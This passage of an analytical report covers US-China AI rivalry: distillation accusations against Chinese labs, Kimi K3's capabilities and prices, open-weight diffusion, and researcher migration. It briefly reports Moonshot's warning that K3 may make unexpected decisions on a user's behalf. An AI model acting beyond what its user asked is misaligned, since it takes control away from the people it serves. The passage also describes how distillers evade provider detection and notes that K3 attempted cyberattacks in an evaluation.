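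DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, so even DeepSeek's share could have been useful. But Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably used it for a small experiment or to start off an internal model. MiniMax's campaign was far larger, and Anthropic watched it in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

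Anthropic argued that Chinese progress did not prove that chip export controls had failed, since much of that progress came from American models. It added that the controls also limit large-scale distillation because it requires advanced chips.

Training on a rival's outputs adds little to a developer's own compute needs. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training the same model once on 400 billion more would take less than 3% as much compute. American data centres generate the teacher model's answers, which, as CNAS notes, leaves Chinese developers' own chips free for other work. A distiller needs chips mainly to build a good base model and to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

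In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he warned that distillation could produce models that seem comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is a weaker claim than saying the models reach real parity, and it fits the evidence that Chinese models do worse on unpublished tests.

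### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

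According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve named American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those models existed.

| Models named by the agencies | First available | Could have helped train the original R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No |
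| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, as OpenAI sold no models under exactly these names | Unclear |

The claim could still be true of later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until December. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is too late to count as "mid-2025", so either the list or the period is wrong.

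The list also leaves out o1, the model that R1 matched. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't reason at length before answering, so distilling them doesn't easily explain how R1 learned to. DeepSeek may have distilled o1 without the agencies finding out or saying so, and V3 may have learned other skills from GPT-4o. Still, the advisory is poor evidence that distillation produced R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

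The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Buying that data would have added little to the figure. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that all of R1's fine-tuning examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens, which would have cost about $384,000 at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output. DeepSeek's saving is much larger if the "true cost" includes what OpenAI spent developing the teacher model.

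### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The advisory says Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July, soon after K3 came out. He said Moonshot had built an internal system to distil American models and switch between access routes to avoid detection. He gave no source or technical evidence, according to the Japanese technology site @IT.

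Some public evidence connects K3 to Claude. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report from The Insider, describes a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. It also cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. Lambert says student models pick up such habits when they are trained on a teacher model's text. K3 could also have picked up some of this habit from web pages that contain Claude's answers, and the habit doesn't show which version of Claude it learned from.

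Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. A large pre-training run takes months, so Fable 5 came too late to shape most of K3's training. Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3 on Fable 5's answers at the end, given how quickly MiniMax switched teacher models, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The older Claude models that the agencies listed for Moonshot are more plausible teachers because the company had many months to use them.

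Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. The agencies' list names the models Moonshot allegedly queried but doesn't show how much K3 gained from them, so it doesn't settle the question. The list even includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. The scale and sophistication suggest that the companies found distillation worth paying for, but don't show how much it improved their models.

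CNAS, which wants much stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that the gain from it is hard to measure. To measure it directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models' weakness on abstract puzzles is not clear evidence either, since it could mean that distillation transfers such skills badly or that the companies prefer to use their limited chips on more profitable skills.

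CNAS relies instead on indirect evidence. It argues that competent companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", and notes that China's industry for supplying expert training data is less developed. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* draws a different conclusion from the last point, predicting that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand for data if distillation ended, and that the loss would be a temporary setback that hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

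In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation was widespread. The practice had spread from research into industry, where companies sold software to automate it and hired workers to prepare the data. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans.

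Reuters found no government document instructing companies to distil American models. Beijing encourages the technique mainly because it produces small, cheap models for factories, and eight government agencies included it in a manufacturing policy in January. The projects Reuters described mostly concern such models, so they show that distillation is common but provide little evidence of its role in K3 or DeepSeek's flagships. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

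The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* looked at the Chinese research literature and found that some researchers were designing distillation methods to avoid detection. Many of these researchers had ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The applications they proposed or described included surveillance and military operations.

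### Whether American companies do the same

Beijing has called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to such theft.

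American developers also train models on competitors' outputs. According to Engadget, OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that he had used its models' output to train xAI's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model. Critics also say that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from the web, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) likewise compares this to training on a rival's outputs.

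These cases undermine the idea that distillation is a uniquely Chinese practice, but they aren't all alike. Thinking Machines had legal permission to learn from an open model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its strongest complaint is therefore about fraudulent accounts, which would break its rules whatever the users did with the answers.

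### Why it is hard to stop

Chinese developers can reach American models through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and cloud services, so each provider sees only part of the traffic. A cloud company's privacy promises may also prevent it from telling the model's developer what customers are asking. Distillers also buy records of legitimate users' conversations with American models, which leaves the developer no suspicious account to find.

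American companies have responded with stricter identity checks, monitoring for unusual patterns of use, and shared warnings. They can also make answers less useful for training, for example by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. The agencies recommend quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without warning. The agencies also want safety researchers told about such changes so that they don't misjudge the model.

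Blocking access to the best models may not prevent useful distillation, because a good teacher need not be the strongest model. Lambert says that developers of open models often get the best results from a smaller, unexpected teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a teacher weaker than its student could help during pre-training in experiments on small models, raising accuracy by 1.3% in one case. Chinese developers could also learn from one another's open models, some of which may already contain skills distilled from American models.

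The earlier compute estimates suggest roughly how much China would lose if all distillation stopped. With a seventh of America's compute, Chinese models should be about ten months behind, but they measure six to eight months behind, a difference equivalent to about doubling their compute. If distillation accounted for all of that difference, losing it would add two to four months to the lag. If distillation cut the compute Chinese developers need to a third, which is within Epoch AI's guess, that alone would put their models less than five months behind. The better tests show a larger gap, so either distillation saves less compute than that or Chinese developers are losing time elsewhere.

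## Kimi K3 and the spread of open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on popular tests. American officials accused the company of using banned chips and threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. Much of the American technology industry, however, defended open models. By late November, the American government had tightened its chip controls but had apparently not sanctioned Moonshot.

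### Close to the frontier in quality and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Like V3, it sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, in this case 16 of 896. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* cites an estimate that K3 uses about 50 billion parameters at a time.

K3's best result was in front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Its front-end score on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, was 1,678, compared with 1,634 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. With that lead, users would be expected to prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 56% of the time. K3 also tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

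Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), that K3 trailed both models overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. It also warned that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf.

K3 was only somewhat cheaper than its American rivals, whereas R1 had been much cheaper. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the costs in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

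| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $50 | $30 | $4.40 |
| Cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index | $2,437 | $5,631 | $3,443 | $712 |
| Output tokens per second | 33 | 73 | 69 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 wrote about twice as many tokens as the typical model. Running the index on K3 therefore cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the four.

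Observers disagreed about how far K3 had closed the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China was now only "a matter of weeks" behind (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told CNN the gap was three to six months, Liu reports, while an analyst at Morningstar doubted that K3 was nearly equal to Fable 5 on real tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised K3's scores in *Import AI 465* (2026) but found the model brittle in places.

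Fedasiuk's figure fits scaling01's estimate from the Artificial Analysis index, but not the longer estimate from Epoch's index. K3 lost third place on the Artificial Analysis index within days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place.

The joint British and American government evaluation in July covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

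An ordinary criminal could still find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, but the public versions keep them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot also can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

### What Washington threatened and what it did

On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of evading export controls. He wrote that it had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The United States bars Nvidia from selling chips of that generation to Chinese companies, and officials repeated the ban in a memo in May.

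Buying the servers without a licence would have been the clearer violation, since the rules on renting chips abroad were ambiguous until November.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which the company denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American technology, which BIS normally denies.

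Bessent apparently did not carry out his threat. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of Moonshot's difficulties in late November, mentions no sanctions on the company. The government's most visible response to distillation was the security agencies' September advisory, which recommended defences but imposed no penalties.

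In late November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over concerns that they had diverted chips to China. Former export-control official Chris McGuire criticised the department for omitting a designation that would have extended the restrictions to foreign-made goods, because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. However, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

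Kratsios's accusation about chips came closest to producing a general policy. The November rule covered both rented chips and exports to Thailand. But officials had been examining Chinese companies' access to chips abroad for months before K3 appeared.

### The argument over open models

Proposals to restrict Chinese models also predated K3. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in adversary countries, with some exceptions. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. If it passed, private companies could still use Chinese models.

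CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) says many companies preferred cheaper Chinese models to more powerful American ones. On 24 July, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. According to Taboga, the letter warned that blanket bans would deny Western companies low-cost models, weaken competition and perhaps slow the adoption of AI.

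Nvidia has an interest in open models because companies that run their own copies need chips. Most American AI labs also signed, which is some evidence that they were not united against Chinese competition. On the day K3 launched, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, had told Axios that American labs were "clearly worried", arguing that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models.

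A ban on Chinese models would also have to distinguish Moonshot's own website and app from copies of K3 that American companies run themselves. Those copies, like copies of R1, send no data to China, but the companies still have to check them for hidden flaws or political bias. Taboga therefore recommends separate rules for remote services and locally run models.

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, used K3 to argue against regulation at home, as he had with R1. He said it showed "how you lose the AI race" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy instead. The AI critic Gary Marcus called for a congressional investigation and questioned whether American companies were spending too much.

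### Xi's offer of open AI

According to Semafor, K3's launch coincided with the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where President Xi Jinping presented China as the world's benefactor of open-source AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that his speech called on countries to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing".

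Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised. It also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Anyone could download the model, but few could run it well because the files take up 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips.

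Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to AI models and earn more than $20 million over 12 months, including their affiliates' earnings, need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had only required large commercial users to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, adds that seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release, mostly at Moonshot's own price.

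### Whether the second market shock was smaller

American share indices fell about as much after K3 as after R1, but different companies lost value. Taboga's study compares closing prices at the start and end of a short period around each event and does not adjust for other news.

| | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
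| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | No data | −35.1% |

The second shock was clearly smaller for chipmakers and larger for Alphabet and Meta. The equal falls for the market as a whole are a little misleading, because the first figure covers one day of trading (a weekend fell between 24 and 27 January) and the second covers two.

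Other news also affected both periods. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the figures don't measure what either model caused. They aren't upper limits either, because good news elsewhere might have hidden part of the effect.

R1 had made investors fear for chip sales, but K3 did not, because it cost nearly as much to use as its American rivals. In Taboga's view, investors saw K3 as another supplier at the existing price, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Z.ai, which had the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, was one such company. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell by only about 1%.

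Investors may also have learned from R1 that cheaper AI doesn't reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. The biggest losers in Taboga's table were Chinese companies, so investors seem to have seen K3 mainly as a problem for Moonshot's competitors in China, although Washington treated it as a Chinese victory over America.

### How open weights reach other countries

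Open weights let a country without its own frontier developer obtain a capable model soon after release. A foreign company or government cannot later cut off access to the model, although the country still needs chips to run it.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, developers had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American models 723 million times. Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of the adapted versions developers uploaded in February 2026.

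These figures show where companies made the models, but not where people use them. They also overstate use, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Most of the spread is below the frontier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all the downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for about four-fifths of the Chinese total. A country that adopts a small Qwen model gets useful AI, but it is far less capable than K3.

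Scientific papers give a better idea of who uses Chinese models. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Zackary Dunivin searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate models that researchers used from those they only mentioned. He looked at papers that used a single family of models, where the choice is most likely to show a real preference. The table gives his estimates for 2026, adjusted for differences between the papers.

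| Papers using one family of models | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| With no observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Outside China, researchers were therefore still twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one. The data end in June 2026, before K3. Much of the growth of Chinese models in science comes from China itself, although the models are available to scientists everywhere and Qwen appears in 62% of papers that compare several model families, almost as often as OpenAI's GPT.

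Jin and colleagues found instead that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The two studies may partly measure different things, since comparing a model with others or citing it is a much weaker form of adoption than choosing it as the only tool for a project.

### Chinese models in the United States

Open weights also let Chinese work spread back to the leading country, the United States. American companies use Chinese models to save money. The startup Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Thinking Machines reportedly trained its own model partly on Kimi K2.5's answers.

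Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% of usage on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their total usage there still grew nearly fortyfold because the market expanded so quickly. OpenRouter is also unusually favourable to cheap models because developers can easily switch between models there. Large companies that need guarantees about security and legal responsibility are less likely to buy through it.

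American dependence on Chinese models may be easy to underestimate. Jin and colleagues found the models in research papers by American companies but almost never in American patents. They suspect that lawyers and concerns about regulation discourage companies from naming the models in formal documents. Alternatively, companies may experiment with Chinese models but choose American ones for their products. The patents can't show which explanation is right.

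The leader can use the follower's models and also learn from its methods. Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. If the claim is right and the methods work elsewhere, American labs can apply them to far more chips than Moonshot has. Open publication could then help the follower win users abroad without helping it catch up.

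### Whether chip controls made China more open

American restrictions may have encouraged the openness that now worries American officials. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied public software projects related to language models to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save compute.

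The proposed explanation is that developers that might lose access to foreign chips or services have more reason to rely on software and models that nobody can take away. Sharing also lets many companies improve the same model, so each needs less compute of its own.

The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and Jin and co-authors describe it as an association. Beijing was already encouraging open collaboration in 2015, and both governments supported open-source AI before the chip controls. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to release weights, since doing so can help a little-known developer attract users abroad. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers while strengthening an existing preference for publishing models, which other countries can use without Washington's permission.

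## Researchers who move between countries

Most of the researchers behind DeepSeek's models received their training in China, and Chinese graduates are now more likely to stay there than they were a few years ago. Far fewer researchers return from the United States, but some who do run leading Chinese AI companies. Returnees also bring experience that a developer can't get from papers or another model's answers.

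### What a researcher knows that a paper leaves out

Papers mostly describe what worked, but the researchers who did the work also remember what failed. Suppose a developer has ten equally promising ways to solve a problem, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time. It will need 5.5 trials on average to find the one that works. If a new recruit has already seen six of the others fail elsewhere, the average falls to 2.5.

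Each trial run to choose a single setting for an AI model can be expensive, as the Allen Institute's were for Olmo 3. The institute published its result, but most frontier companies keep such results secret, and an employee who has seen one can pass it on in a sentence. A developer that is short of chips has the most to gain from hiring that employee.

Engineers also learn habits by training large models, such as how to tell a harmless jump in the error from the first sign that a run is failing. Experienced researchers have a better idea of which small experiments will still work at full scale, and so of which ideas deserve the chips. (Some departing employees have taken confidential files too, but that is theft, and most of what a researcher knows fits in no file.)

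What researchers know about a company's methods goes out of date, so someone who left an American company two years ago knows little about its current methods, though they can still do good research. In Gan's model, diffusion includes what returning researchers remember but not what they discover afterwards, which counts as the follower's own research.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of everyone they could find who co-wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They took each researcher's affiliations from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. Their update, which the Hoover Institution (2026) published in June, added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

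| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Many of the American connections were brief. Of the 49 authors in the first study with such a connection, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more, and only three of those nine were still at American institutions.

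The core team may be more international than the full list of authors. Only 10 of the 31 people credited on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, compared with more than half of all authors whose affiliations are known. About a quarter of the people credited on the V3 paper labelled data or worked on business and compliance rather than research.

Some of the career histories look wrong. They place DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and a university in New York State with a decade-long record there. A history under the name of DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, shows repeated moves between the United States and China, although the founder studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. The catalogue most likely merged researchers who share a name.

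Such errors would exaggerate DeepSeek's American connections. They would also make the authors with those connections look more distinguished, because a merged profile combines two people's citations. The update calls these 80 authors the most accomplished in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, but merged profiles could account for some of that average. The catalogue could also miss American connections, since someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing would appear never to have left China. But DeepSeek could be a company of returnees only if the catalogue had missed a great many American degrees.

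### Yang Zhilin and the people who stayed

Moonshot depends more visibly on one returnee, Yang Zhilin. He graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers, some with leading figures in the field. He founded Moonshot in 2023, and the company released Kimi K3 in 2026.

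Yang's training clearly helped, but his career can't show how much, because Moonshot could also read DeepSeek's papers and had access to American models' answers.

Few people with Yang's background have returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were studying or working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

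Yang is one of the ten. Another also founded a company, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. The number of returnees is therefore a poor measure of their importance, because one returnee can start a company that comes within months of the frontier.

The 87% is also a poor guide to younger researchers, because everyone in the group had reached the United States by 2019. By then, Chinese graduates of American doctoral programmes had long tended to stay. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nine in ten of those who completed AI doctorates through 2018 stayed at least five years.

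### Staying in China

The larger change is among researchers who never leave their home country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) identified where 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025 had studied and where they worked. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

The next table shows where authors took their first degrees and where the Chinese graduates went to work. *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper 세계일보, reported both sets of percentages from the study.

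| Of every 100 authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China, now working in China | 26 | 39 |
| First degree in China, now working in the United States | 15 | 12 |
| First degree in the United States | 20 | 13 |

The two years aren't perfectly comparable because the 2022 study drew a much smaller random sample, while the 2025 study covered the 40% of authors whose careers Carnegie could trace. Counting conference authors also leaves out people whose employers no longer let them publish. Google fell from first to seventh place among the institutions in the study, which could reflect greater secrecy as much as a loss of talent.

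The Economist reached a similar conclusion from its own analysis of NeurIPS authors. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports that the share of Chinese graduates who stayed in China for further study and research rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025, and the share returning from abroad rose from 12% to 28%.

The second increase applies to a shrinking group. If the return rate covers everyone who went abroad, then of every 100 graduates in 2019, 30 stayed and 70 left, and about 8 of the 70 came back. In 2025, 68 stayed and 32 left, and about 9 came back. Returnees therefore made up nearly the same share of Chinese graduates in both years, and almost all the growth came from people who had stayed in China.

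### The recent returns

Senior researchers are a partial exception. Headhunters counted more than 30 high-level researchers who moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. They include Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice-president who now leads AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

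Thirty is small compared with the roughly 1,250 Chinese-educated authors whom Carnegie found working in the United States. The headhunters also earn money from such moves, so they may exaggerate them. Still, Wu and Yao took with them recent experience of frontier development, which is more useful than knowledge of methods that have since become widely known.

Pay has become less of an obstacle to returning to China. One Beijing headhunter booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced layoffs in April 2026, and some of his clients let him match or exceed American salaries, according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. A recruitment company cited in the same article found that 12% more recent graduates returned to China to look for work in 2025 than in 2024. That figure covers all fields, so it shows a general trend rather than a movement of AI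 researchers.

The longest series on departures also covers a period before ChatGPT appeared. ICAS, a think tank on US-China relations, cites research that counted about 900 scientists leaving the United States in 2010, 48% of them for China, and about 2,600 in 2021, 67% of them for China. The number moving to China roughly quadrupled in those eleven years.

### American visa and hiring rules

In June 2020, President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions had links to China's military-industrial programmes. The order was still in force in November 2026, when Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, called for its repeal in the Washington Post. The Chinese news report *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises his argument that America's rapid progress depends heavily on Chinese talent.

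Trump's second administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In September 2025, for example, the administration put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners.

Suspicion has probably driven people away as well. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and undisclosed links to China, and many of its cases against academics collapsed. In a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, cited by ICAS, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving. But many people who consider leaving don't go, as the 87 who stayed show.

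Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that restrictions weaken American research more than they harm China. The makeup of American AI companies supports this argument. Chinese universities educated about 35% of the Carnegie authors working in the United States. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list in which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory are from China, and an analysis that found 15% of GPT-5's contributors had a degree from a Chinese university.

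Fewer Chinese students in America would eventually mean fewer returnees with American experience, but also more researchers who spend their whole careers in China. In Gan's terms, the restrictions would reduce diffusion and strengthen the follower's own research. In Gan's main case, a fall in diffusion and an equal percentage rise in the follower's own research would roughly cancel out. But returnees are only one of several channels of diffusion, so the gain to Chinese research could easily outweigh the loss of diffusion.

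### Chinese limits on travel

Beijing has started to treat its AI researchers as an asset to protect. In 2025, officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign travel, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country as well as seniority.

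That spring, Beijing also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Two of Manus's founders could not leave China while officials investigated the sale.

In September, the government extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both accounts of the approval system rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many employees it covers. Separately, new public rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

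These limits could deter researchers whom China wants to bring back from abroad. A Chinese researcher at Google who is considering a senior job in Beijing now has to think about whether their whole family will still be free to travel. Younger engineers who want international careers may leave earlier, before they become important enough to need permission. Over the same two years, China has also tried to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants.

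### Whether movement narrows the gap

On balance, migration still favours the United States. Among the Carnegie authors, 2,300 people with first degrees from elsewhere worked in the United States, while 155 American graduates worked abroad. China had 1,847 graduates abroad and 118 foreign graduates at home. These figures classify people by where they took their first degree, so a Chinese researcher who went home after ten years in California is counted only as working in China. The figures don't measure what returnees learned abroad, but they show that the United States gains many more researchers from China than it loses to it.

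DeepSeek is good evidence that a follower no longer needs many returnees. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests within weeks, with a workforce that had mostly trained in China. Moonshot, whose founder trained in America, has done about as well since. Two companies are too few to settle the question, particularly when both could also use published methods and distillation. The coming models from ByteDance and Tencent may be more informative, because both companies hired research leaders directly from leading American labs. If they gain on DeepSeek without a comparable gain in chips or data, those leaders' recent experience will be a plausible reason.

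### Whether shared careers reduce mistrust

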